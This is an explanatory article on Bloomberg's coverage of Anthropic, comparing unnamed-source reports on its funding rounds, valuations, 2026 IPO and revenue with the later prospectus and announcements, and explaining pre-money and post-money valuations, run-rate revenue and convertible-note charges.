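# Bloomberg's coverage of Anthropic: funding, investors and policy disputes

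## Anthropic, Bloomberg and reports from unnamed sources

Anthropic is an American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, and it had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. It went public on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion. This was the largest initial public offering in history, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

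Bloomberg L.P. is a private company in New York. Its main product is the Terminal, a subscription service that gives banks and investment firms market data, news and trading tools. Its news division, Bloomberg News, writes primarily for those subscribers, who want to know which companies are raising money, from whom and at what price. For most of its history, Anthropic published little about its fundraising, and much of what Bloomberg reported on the subject came from unnamed sources.

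### How a private company's finances reach the public

A private company in the United States does not have to publish its accounts. It shows them to shareholders, lenders and prospective investors, usually in confidence, and everyone else depends on what the company announces or what somebody passes to a reporter. *Anthropic's S-1*, a review by Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares, traces the record on Anthropic to two large funding rounds that the company announced itself, investor materials that reached the press, and a competitor's filing that disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract.

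Before a company can first sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), it must register the offering with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which discloses the company's finances, ownership and risks. Investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so someone is legally accountable for its figures, which is not the case when a news story attributes the same figures to an unnamed person.

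On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, adding only that it had not yet set the price or the number of shares. It made the announcement under Rule 135, which limits such notices to a few basic facts. MLex noted in *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) that the draft's account of the company's risks was not public. The public version followed on October 26 and ran to more than 300 pages, about 94 of them on risks. For nearly five months, regulators, lawyers and bankers could read a full account of Anthropic's finances that the public could not. Nolan wrote that parts of it leaked through drafts and pitches to prospective investors.

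Readers still needed press reports after the filing because its half-year accounts stopped at the end of June. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) took the third-quarter revenue figure in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* from Bloomberg.

### What Bloomberg publishes, and where it appears

Several parts of Bloomberg cover Anthropic. Bloomberg News reporters write the news stories, and Bloomberg Opinion columnists give their own views. Bloomberg Television interviews executives live, so viewers know who is speaking. Bloomberg Law and Bloomberg Government, subscription sites for lawyers and people who deal with government, carry many of the same news stories, but non-subscribers can read only the headline and the first few lines.

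Other outlets buy Bloomberg's stories and run them at length. Fortune ran its story on the confidential filing as *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* (Fiegerman, 2026), with Bloomberg in the byline. The Philadelphia Inquirer and the Indian broadcaster NDTV have done the same with other stories. These copies are often the best way for readers without a subscription to see how Bloomberg sourced a claim, since the sourcing tends to appear below the part of the story that Bloomberg's own sites show for free.

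Bloomberg's coverage of Anthropic rests on several kinds of sources. Some reports rely on people whom Bloomberg does not identify. *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026), from late March, is typical. It cites "people familiar with the matter", who described early talks with banks and asked for anonymity because the information was not public. A report based on documents is stronger in one respect, because its figures do not depend on anyone's memory, but readers still have to trust Bloomberg's account of what the documents are. An opinion column presents an argument under the writer's own name, often from facts that are already public. One example is Lee (2025), *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, which concerns the dispute with the Trump administration.

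Outlets also relay each other's scoops, with credit. The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported before the IPO that Anthropic was preparing shares with extra votes for its founders. Reuters relayed the report in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, and added that Anthropic had not immediately responded to its questions. Bloomberg cited its own source, "a person familiar with the matter". Journalists call this matching a story, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* uses the term.

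Bloomberg's report matched The Information's and may be independent confirmation, but its wording doesn't rule out that both newsrooms spoke to the same person. The Information had cited one person close to Anthropic for the size of chief executive Dario Amodei's stake. The prospectus later settled the main point by setting out a share structure that concentrates power in the seven founders.

### The IPO story of August 21, 2026

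Bloomberg's story on the size of the planned IPO uses almost all of these kinds of sourcing. Bloomberg had published it by the evening of August 20, US time, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the full text under the title *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it*. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had set the record in June.

| Claim in the story | Basis that Bloomberg gave | What a reader could check |
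|---|---|---|
| Anthropic expects to match or beat the size of SpaceX's IPO | "People familiar with the matter" | Nothing at the time; later, the size of the sale but not the August expectation |
| A public filing could come as soon as the end of August | The same people | Later, the date of the filing |
| Finance chief Krishna Rao avoided the question of valuation in investor briefings | The same people | Other outlets' reports on the briefings |
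| A credit line of more than about $10 billion is nearly final | "People familiar with the matter" | Nothing at the time |
| Net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025 | Documents seen by Bloomberg News | Later, the prospectus |
| Second-quarter revenue and run-rate revenue | Earlier Bloomberg reports | The sourcing of those reports |
| Three banks are working on the IPO; OpenAI is looking at a 2027 listing | Earlier Bloomberg reports | The sourcing of those reports |
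| Founders may get super-voting shares | One person, with credit to The Information for reporting it first | Later, the prospectus |
| SpaceX raised $75 billion, or $86.2 billion with extra shares | Data that Bloomberg compiled | SpaceX's public filings |
| US IPOs had raised $160.6 billion in 2026 by August 19, against a record $195.2 billion in 2021 | Data that Bloomberg compiled | Other firms' counts |
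| Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and has filed confidentially | None | The company's own announcements |

Only the first row supports the headline claim. The SpaceX figures are solid, but they are a comparison and aren't evidence that Anthropic would match them. Bloomberg's remark that such a sale would easily make 2026 a record year holds if the sale raises $75 billion, since adding that to $160.6 billion gives $235.6 billion, well above the 2021 total. Only the unnamed people vouched for the $75 billion.

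The rows that point to earlier Bloomberg reports are the hardest to judge. In March, "some of the people" told Bloomberg that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were expected to be under consideration for key roles. Bloomberg repeated this almost word for word in the June story that Fortune carried. The August report said Anthropic "is working with" the three banks and attributed this to what "Bloomberg News has reported". Further reporting may well have firmed up the claim in between, but a reader in August cannot tell what it was based on without going back through the archive.

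The loss figure has better support because a second newsroom reported the same number from a document it could name. In September, Reuters reported on a draft of the prospectus, and Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, relayed its figure of a $42 billion loss for 2025.

Stories also lose sourcing details when other outlets rewrite them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic hopes to surpass SpaceX’s record IPO raise when it finally floats* (2026), a rewrite of Bloomberg's story published the same evening, drops the credit to The Information. It attributes the claim about super-voting shares to "Bloomberg's sources", although Bloomberg had only one source for it. It also says Anthropic is "privately hoping" for a record, while Bloomberg wrote that the company "expects" one.

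### Caveats, update numbers and corrections

Bloomberg's August story included the standard warning that talks were continuing and that details including the size "could change, the people said". With that warning, the claim is about what Anthropic expected in August, which no later event can strictly refute. The phrase "as soon as the end of this month" gives an earliest date but no latest one, so the sentence was not false even though Anthropic filed publicly eight weeks after the end of August. The forecast therefore contains less information than a quick reader may assume.

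The number in brackets after many Bloomberg headlines counts updates. Fortune published its copy of the June 1 filing story at 12:29 p.m. Eastern time. About two hours later, the Bloomberg Government site carried the story as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), with "(3)" after the headline. The description of when Anthropic had raised $65 billion had changed from "recently" to "last week". Syndicated copies can therefore preserve different versions of one story. NDTV's copy of the August story, *Anthropic May Go Public This Month*, opens with a different sentence, about overwhelming demand from investors, although NDTV stated that it had changed only the headline.

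"(Correct)" marks a version that fixes an error. It appears on Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025), an unnamed-source report on a funding round, and on Lee's column. The mark does not show which fact was wrong or whether the error mattered. The funding report first cites "a person familiar with the matter" and two sentences later "some of the people", so the number of sources is unclear. A retraction is much more serious than a correction. When Bloomberg withdrew a story about a Federal Reserve climate program, it replaced the text with a notice that the story had been wrong. Quinson signed the notice, *Bloomberg Retracts Incorrect Story on Fed’s Climate Program* (2025).

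A headline without a "CORRECTED" tag is weak evidence that a story was never corrected. The International Fact-Checking Network's page *Criteria 6.5* includes one news agency's editing rules, which require editors to replace that tag with an "UPDATE" number when a newer version goes out. Those are not Bloomberg's rules, but they show how later updates can make an earlier correction hard to see.

### Who talks, and why

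Bloomberg has had strict rules on unnamed sources. Soon after it bought BusinessWeek in 2009, its editor-in-chief, Matthew Winkler, sent staff a memo that leaked and that Gawker published as *Bloomberg Boss Lectures Businessweek Newbies*. Winkler objected to the phrase "people familiar with the situation" on its own and wanted reporters to say how many people there were and how they knew. He accepted "three people familiar with the meeting." The August 2026 story falls short of that standard because it gives neither the number of sources nor any hint of their position, though the rules may have changed since the memo. The story does paraphrase its sources rather than quote them, in keeping with Bloomberg's handbook, *The Bloomberg Way*, which forbade direct quotation of anonymous sources. Executive editor Susan Goldberg reminded staff of that rule in a note that Talking Biz News published.

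The news agency AP has stricter rules. Its reporters must describe an unnamed source as specifically as possible, give the source's motive where relevant, and explain as far as they can how they obtained leaked documents. Bloomberg's phrase "documents seen by Bloomberg News" would not meet the last requirement.

Almost everyone who knows the details of a share sale stands to gain or lose by it, so sources' motives matter. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, relayed a Financial Times report from the same month in which a handful of Anthropic's backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more. Those backers owned shares that would be worth more if buyers believed the forecast. Banks typically earn a percentage of what an offering raises. The company could say very little in public between its two filings, and a leak can be a way to test investors' interest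 without legal penalty. A prospective buyer might also talk, perhaps to bring the price down. Henry Blodget, the co-founder of Business Insider, defended the use of unnamed sources, arguing that most employees in business aren't allowed to speak to reporters, but conceded, as Poynter summarised it in 2011, that some sources spin and plant information.

None of this reveals who spoke to Bloomberg in August, and a source with a stake in the story may still be telling the truth. Winkler held that the most accurate sources are those taking part in the action, but they also have the most at stake, which is a reason to doubt them in every story of this type.

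Comparing outlets helps somewhat. Gizmodo reported that CNBC's own unnamed sources described Rao's meetings with investors, so the meetings probably took place. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* cites a New York Times report in which two people said Anthropic's bankers were giving potential investors a value of about $2 trillion. Bloomberg's sources said Rao avoided discussing the company's value. The two accounts can both be right, though each is incomplete, since bankers may discuss a a figure that a finance chief will not.

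### Jack Clark and the ties between the two companies

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, used to cover artificial intelligence and cloud computing for Bloomberg, according to Axios (2024). He was long Anthropic's head of policy and more recently its head of public benefit. His biography at CSET, a Georgetown research centre, lists him as a former "neural network reporter at Bloomberg". In *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, Barr (2025), who was his editor, recalls that Clark worked on the Big Tech team in Bloomberg's San Francisco newsroom, and recalls telling him that leaving for OpenAI was a terrible idea. As a journalist, Clark also wrote about an AI safety paper by Amodei, who was then at Google and later became his co-founder.

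It is unclear whether Bloomberg generally tells its readers that Clark used to work there. Lee's October 2025 column focused on an essay by Clark and introduced him as "a former technology journalist" without naming Bloomberg at that point. The name would have been of some use to readers, but Clark had left nine years earlier, and a single introduction cannot establish a general practice. The IPO stories of June and August 2026 do not mention him, so they had no connection to disclose.

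The documented link between the two businesses is technical. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data, and Bloomberg built it into the Terminal, according to WatersTechnology's *Agentic AI comes to Bloomberg Terminal via Anthropic protocol*. In September, Bloomberg (2026) announced another product based on the protocol, which lets clients connect Bloomberg's data to their own AI applications. Any company can use the protocol without paying Anthropic, so neither product is evidence of a contract between the two companies. For news about companies that do have a commercial relationship with Bloomberg L.P., a later edition of *The Bloomberg Way* covers reporting on customers and separating news from sales, according to Talking Biz News.

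## Funding rounds and valuations

Anthropic completed four large funding rounds between March 2025 and May 2026, and its valuation rose from $61.5 billion to $965 billion. Bloomberg reported on all four rounds before the company announced them. Comparing those reports with the results takes some care, because there are two standard ways to state a valuation and headline writers seldom specify which they mean.

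### Pre-money and post-money valuation

The pre-money valuation is the value that a company and its investors agree on before the new investment. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new investment. Investors who put in an amount I at a pre-money valuation of P own I / (P + I) of the company.

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) gave a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money. Two months later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) gave a pre-money valuation of $350 billion for the same deal. Both figures are right, since they differ by the $30 billion raised. The new investors together received about 7.9% of the company (30/380).

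On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in its next round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which makes the pre-money valuation $900 billion. Sixteen days earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) had put the pre-money valuation at more than $900 billion, "not including the investment". The pre-money valuation had therefore hardly changed, although comparing the two headline figures would suggest a 7% increase.

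### Why a valuation is not a selling price

A funding round sets a price per share, and the valuation is that price multiplied by all the company's shares. In May investors bought about 6.7% of Anthropic, and the $965 billion valuation applied their price to the other 93% as well. An owner selling the whole company would have needed buyers for almost 15 times as much stock. Many of those buyers would presumably have been less keen than the May investors, so the owner would probably have had to accept less per share, though a single buyer might have paid extra for control. Investors in private rounds also usually get preferred shares, which carry rights such as being repaid first if the company is sold cheaply. Employees' ordinary shares lack those rights, but the valuation counts them at the same price.

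Valuations can also differ widely between investors at about the same time. In late April 2026, Amazon was investing $5 billion in Anthropic at a $350 billion valuation while other investors were offering to invest at more than $900 billion. These figures come from *Anthropic weighs funding offers at over $900 billion valuation, tops OpenAI* (Ghaffary, Mascarenhas and Ludlow, 2026), a Bloomberg story that India's Business Standard ran.

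Investors offered to buy Anthropic employees' shares at a $350 billion valuation. The news aggregator Techmeme, in *Sources: Anthropic completes an employee tender offer*, relayed Bloomberg's report that the sale fell short of the $6 billion investors wanted because employees held on to their shares ahead of the IPO.

### Advance reports and final terms

The Information sometimes reported Anthropic's fundraising before Bloomberg did. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic in Early Talks With Investors to Raise $2 Billion* (2023) credited The Information, which had also given a possible valuation of up to $30 billion, but Bloomberg's own sources said the valuation was not yet set. By December 2023 the talks were about raising $750 million at a valuation of no more than $18.4 billion, with the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures leading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $750 Million,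 Led by Menlo Ventures* (2023). The Information had reported those talks first too. The two stories may concern separate deals, but Bloomberg's caution about the $30 billion figure looks sensible in hindsight.

From 2025 onwards, the sums kept growing between the first report and the final deal. In February 2025, Bloomberg Law reported that investors wanted more shares than were on offer and that the round would exceed the $2 billion previously reported (*General Catalyst, MGX in Talks to Join Anthropic Megaround*, 2025). Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March. Bloomberg Law reported that by July, investors were offering to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of more than $100 billion, well above its existing $61.5 billion valuation, although the company was not formally raising money (*Anthropic Draws Investor Interest at Over $100 Billion Valuation*, 2025).

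The corrected August story on the next round gave a range of $3 billion to $5 billion, including about $1 billion from the investment firm Iconiq Capital. Six days later, Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Up to $10 Billion in New Funding* (2025) that strong demand had doubled the upper limit to $10 billion. The round, which Iconiq led, raised $13 billion, according to *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation* (2025), the announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

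The same thing happened in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) correctly named GIC and the investment firm Coatue Management as the planned lead investors. Within three weeks, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the expected sum had doubled. By February 10, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put the sum above $20 billion, and Anthropic announced $30 billion two days later.

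Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) that in April Anthropic resisted offers at valuations of about $800 billion, then began considering higher ones. According to The Standard's *Anthropic weighs new funding round at valuation exceeding US$900 billion*, TechCrunch reported the same day that the offers were for around $50 billion.

| Date of report | Reported by | Sum and valuation reported | Final sum and pre-money valuation |
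|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 4, 2023 | The Information, then Bloomberg | $2 billion; up to $30 billion, from The Information only | By December, talks on $750 million at up to $18.4 billion |
| Feb. 7, 2025 | Bloomberg | More than $2 billion | $3.5 billion at $58 billion (March 2025) |
| July 16, 2025 | Bloomberg | Offers at over $100 billion | $13 billion at $170 billion (September 2025) |
| Aug. 15, 2025 (corrected version) | Bloomberg | $3 billion to $5 billion at $170 billion | The same round |
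| Aug. 21, 2025 | Bloomberg | Up to $10 billion | The same round |
| Jan. 7, 2026 | Bloomberg | $10 billion at $350 billion pre-money | $30 billion at $350 billion (February 2026) |
| Jan. 27, 2026 | Financial Times, then Bloomberg | About $20 billion at $350 billion | The same round |
| Feb. 10, 2026 | Bloomberg | More than $20 billion | The same round |
| Apr. 15, 2026 | Bloomberg | Offers at about $800 billion or more, resisted | $65 billion at $900 billion (May 2026) |
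| Apr. 29, 2026 | Bloomberg; TechCrunch the same day | Over $900 billion; TechCrunch: about $50 billion at $850 billion to $900 billion | The same round |
| May 12, 2026 | Bloomberg | At least $30 billion at over $900 billion pre-money | The same round |

A story's credit to a rival outlet is the only firm evidence here of who reported the news first. A story without one may still have run an hour after another outlet's.

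Every report from 2025 onwards that gave a sum for a round was too low or gave only a minimum. A report that says "at least" or "more than" is still correct if the final sum is higher. The two August 2025 stories gave maximums of $5 billion and then $10 billion, and the final sum was $13 billion. The May 2026 round totalled $65 billion, but large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of that. The remaining $50 billion matched the figure TechCrunch had given and was still well above Bloomberg's minimum of $30 billion.

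Bloomberg was much more accurate on valuation, partly because the pre-money valuation does not depend on how much a company raises. At $350 billion pre-money, investors pay the same price per share whether the round brings in $10 billion or $30 billion, and only the post-money figure changes, from $360 billion to $380 billion. A reporter who learns the agreed price early can therefore get it right even if the round later triples in size. The $170 billion reported in August 2025 also matches the final terms exactly if Bloomberg's source meant the value before the investment. If the source meant the value after a $5 billion investment, the report was about 3% too low.

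Bloomberg's reports on the timing of the funding rounds were also accurate, though they came shortly before the announcements. On February 10, its sources expected an announcement about the investment firm MGX within days, and it came on February 12. In May, one source expected the round to close as soon as the end of the month, and Anthropic announced it on May 28. Much of the negotiating was presumably over by the time of these reports. The July 2025 report, published about seven weeks before the deal, was correct but far less informative. It gave a figure of "more than $100 billion", and the actual figure was $170 billion.

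This record probably makes Bloomberg look more reliable than it was, because reports of talks that came to nothing are harder to find. Companies don't announce failed rounds, so there is no announcement to lead readers back to the earlier stories. The closest cases here are the $2 billion talks of 2023, the employee share sale that fell short and the offers at an $800 billion valuation. Bloomberg had written that it was unclear whether Anthropic would accept those offers, so its report was accurate even though they led to no round at that price.

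None of the three involved an advanced deal that collapsed after Bloomberg reported it. Investors were also competing to buy Anthropic's shares during all the completed rounds, so a similar report about a company struggling to raise money would deserve less confidence.

### MGX

Bloomberg followed the Abu Dhabi investor MGX from early talks to a completed deal. MGX was among the firms discussing an investment in February 2025. That October, Amodei met its representatives, including chief executive Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, on a tour of the Middle East, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). One of Bloomberg's sources stressed that these talks were preliminary, which suggests that the February discussions had produced little. However, Bloomberg later described MGX as "adding to its commitment", which implies that it already had some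 stake by early 2026.

On February 10, 2026, Bloomberg reported that MGX was close to investing hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. Two days later, Anthropic named MGX as one of five firms that co-led the round alongside the two leaders, GIC and Coatue. Even $1 billion would have been only about 3% of the $30 billion raised, so the co-lead title is a poor guide to how much MGX invested. MGX invested again in May, when Anthropic listed it among the significant investors but not the co-leaders.

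### The IPO against Bloomberg's August report

Bloomberg reported in August that Anthropic expected to match or beat SpaceX's $75 billion and to file publicly as soon as the end of that month. Anthropic filed on October 26.

The size turned out to be right, but it had looked wrong eight days before the sale. On November 10, during a sharp sell-off in AI stocks, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. That would have raised at most $64.4 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. The underwriters, the banks running the sale, also had an option to buy more shares. Exercising it in full at the top price would have brought the total to about $74 billion, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO*. That was still below SpaceX's figure, even excluding SpaceX's own extra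 shares.

Demand then pushed up both the price and the number of shares. On November 18, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold almost 24 million of those shares and received about $2 billion. Anthropic itself raised about $79.4 billion, which alone was more than SpaceX's $75 billion.

The underwriters used their full option to buy extra shares, bringing the total sold to 1.127 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. At $83 each, the shares raised about $93.5 billion. SpaceX's total, including extra shares, was $86.2 billion. Anthropic therefore holds the record whether the extra shares are counted for both companies or for neither.

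Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and other strategic partners agreed to buy $26 billion of stock from Anthropic at the IPO price in a separate private sale. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) adds this to the $81.3 billion to give a third total, $107.3 billion. The private sale was not a public offering, so it does not belong in a comparison of IPO sizes.

### Three valuations from one price range

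Outlets reported valuations of $1.02 trillion, $1.3 trillion or $1.4 trillion based on the November 10 price range, and none of them made a mistake. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, traced the difference to which shares each figure counted.

The lower figure includes only the roughly 13.09 billion shares expected to be outstanding after the IPO and the private sale. The higher figures are "fully diluted", so they also include stock options, restricted stock units (promised shares that employees usually receive after working for a set time) and other securities that could become shares. Dividing $1.4 trillion by $78 gives a diluted count of about 18 billion, almost 5 billion more. The $1.3 trillion and $1.4 trillion figures use the same share count, the first at the midpoint of the price range and the second at the top.

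| Shares counted | At $70 | At $74 | At $78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding (13.09 billion) | $916 billion | $969 billion | $1.02 trillion |
| Fully diluted (about 18 billion) | $1.26 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

The lower share count leaves out shares that employees are likely to receive. The higher one counts each option as a full share, although holders must pay to exercise their options and some may never do so. The diluted valuation is more comparable with May's $965 billion because investors in private rounds normally count options too. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, reported a diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the final price of $83.

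Mixing outstanding and diluted share counts can reverse a comparison. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) described the new terms as below the $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion that investors had discussed, according to an earlier Bloomberg report. That holds only if those investors were counting outstanding shares. If they were using the diluted count, the new valuation range overlapped with theirs and extended higher.

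The same problem affected reports on the first day of trading, November 19. The shares opened at $111.50, which Constantin reported as a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and rose as high as $114.99, according to CBS News. They closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026) reported a value of $1.3 trillion at the close in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. The share price fell about 13% from open to close, but the two valuations suggest a drop of more than a third. The $2 trillion figure fits the diluted share count, while the $1.3 trillion figure fits the outstanding shares.

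Public trading has not produced agreement about what Anthropic is worth. In October, the research firm New Constructs had valued it at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of the diluted valuation at the IPO price. The shares fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the debut, well below the IPO price, before closing at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They reached a record $124.17 on December 4, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. in New York, the Chinese news site TMTPost reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. At $114.44, the shares were 38% above the IPO price.

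## Revenue and the money from Amazon and Google

Investors kept paying more for Anthropic largely because its sales were growing fast. Until the prospectus came out, most public sales figures were run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year. A company that earned $1 billion last month has a run-rate of $12 billion, even if it earned half as much the month before.

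### Run-rate and booked revenue

Bloomberg reported or relayed an annual revenue run rate for Anthropic of $4 billion in July 2025, $9 billion at the end of that year, $14 billion and then $19 billion in early 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. Revenue kept rising during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. By the end of July, the run rate was above $65 billion, higher than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

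Booked revenue is what a company has earned in a period and recorded in its accounts. Citing the prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic booked $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. The run-rate at the end of 2025 was about twice that year's booked revenue because sales in the last weeks of the year were far above the year's average.

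Multiplying each quarter's booked revenue by four allows a closer check.

| Quarter | Booked revenue | Times four | Run-rate reported around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | $3.1 billion | $4 billion in July |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | $9 billion at the start, $14 billion and $19 billion during the quarter, $30 billion in April |
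| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | $30 billion in April, $47 billion in May |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | Over $65 billion at the end of July |

Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four annualizes average sales over three months, while a run-rate annualizes sales from the latest few weeks. If a company is growing steadily, its run-rate in the middle of the quarter should roughly match the quarterly revenue times four. Anthropic's $47 billion run-rate from May is within 2% of the $46.2 billion calculated from its second-quarter revenue. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 did the same multiplication in August, in *牛来！A社营收暴涨1400%，最新季度入账115亿美元* (2026), and also found the two figures close. Nothing in the booked revenue suggests that Anthropic inflated its run-rate.

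The third quarter shows how quickly a run-rate can become a poor guide to future revenue. The run-rate more than doubled between April and the end of July. If sales had kept growing at close to that pace, third-quarter revenue would have been far above $68 billion on an annual basis, so growth must have slowed sharply in August and September. Booked revenue still rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, but most of that increase had already happened by the end of July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), new model pricing and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is too little to explain the whole slowdown.

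A run-rate also assumes that customers will keep buying. Anthropic charges many of them by usage. According to a Reuters report relayed by Dina, Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that many of its largest customers had no long-term contracts and could cut or stop their spending. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

### Bloomberg's documents and the prospectus

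In a mid-August story that Fortune (2026) ran, Bloomberg reported from documents it had seen that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier. The prospectus later gave $11.555 billion and the same $787 million. It also gave a 2025 net loss of $41.965 billion, which matched Bloomberg's figure of "almost $42 billion". According to Mowshowitz, Bloomberg put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion in October. That was about 1% below the $17.0 billion in Anthropic's amended filing.

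These matches show that the documents were genuine and that Bloomberg copied them correctly. They aren't independent evidence that the numbers are sound, since Anthropic produced both the documents and the prospectus.

### Where the $42 billion loss came from

Anthropic's net loss in 2025 was about nine times its revenue. Dina reported that most of the loss, about $34 billion, was an accounting charge rather than money Anthropic had spent, and that the operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $8.06 billion.

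The charge comes mainly from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend $1 billion with the right to convert the loan into 100 million shares at $10 each. If the shares rise to $40, the investor has a right to $4 billion of stock. A company that carries the notes at their current value must then add $3 billion to its debts and record a $3 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. The debt disappears when the investor converts, but the charge reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who give up $4 billion of stock for $1 billion.

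Rising valuations made Anthropic's net losses larger. In the first half of 2026, it had a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Its operating loss was only $693 million. In the third quarter, it had a net loss of $23.3 billion, including $21.9 billion in non-cash revaluations, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

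Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes the investor's gain as the issuer's charge and cites Amazon's $12.3 billion quarterly gain as an example. The principle holds for convertible notes, but the example fits poorly because Amazon's gain came mainly from preferred stock, which is not among the instruments Anthropic attributed its charges to.

In the August IPO story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran, Bloomberg contrasted the 2025 net loss with positive "adjusted operating income" in the second quarter of 2026. The two measures cover different costs as well as different periods. Operating income is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including staff and computing. Anthropic's adjusted version leaves out employees' stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Net income includes all gains and expenses, including the revaluations.

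The claim that Anthropic had its first profitable quarter refers to operating profit, not net profit. Before the second quarter ended, The Wall Street Journal obtained investor materials that forecast an operating profit of $559 million, and Bloomberg verified them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now*. That forecast included the cost of training models but left out stock-based pay. The actual operating profit was $974 million after subtracting stock-based pay, so Anthropic beat the forecast on a stricter measure. It still had a large net loss because of the revaluations.

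Bloomberg reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which would be a profit of about $1.9 billion. Anthropic's stock-based pay that quarter was $1.1 billion, and Sacra puts the charges for matching donations to charity at about $2 billion. Subtracting both leaves an operating loss of roughly $1.2 billion. By this stricter measure, the second quarter was probably still Anthropic's only profitable one.

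### Sales through cloud platforms

Many customers buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to a Bloomberg story that Business Standard published as *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (2026).

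There are two ways to record such a sale. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $16, gross accounting shows $100 of revenue and a $16 expense, while net accounting shows $84 of revenue. The profit is the same, but gross revenue is 19% higher. Accounting rules require the gross method for a company that is the "principal" in the sale, which broadly means it controls the service, sets the price and is responsible for delivery.

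Anthropic considers itself the principal and uses the gross method. OpenAI told investors and employees that this inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June Reuters report cited in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic replied that it was following established accounting standards.

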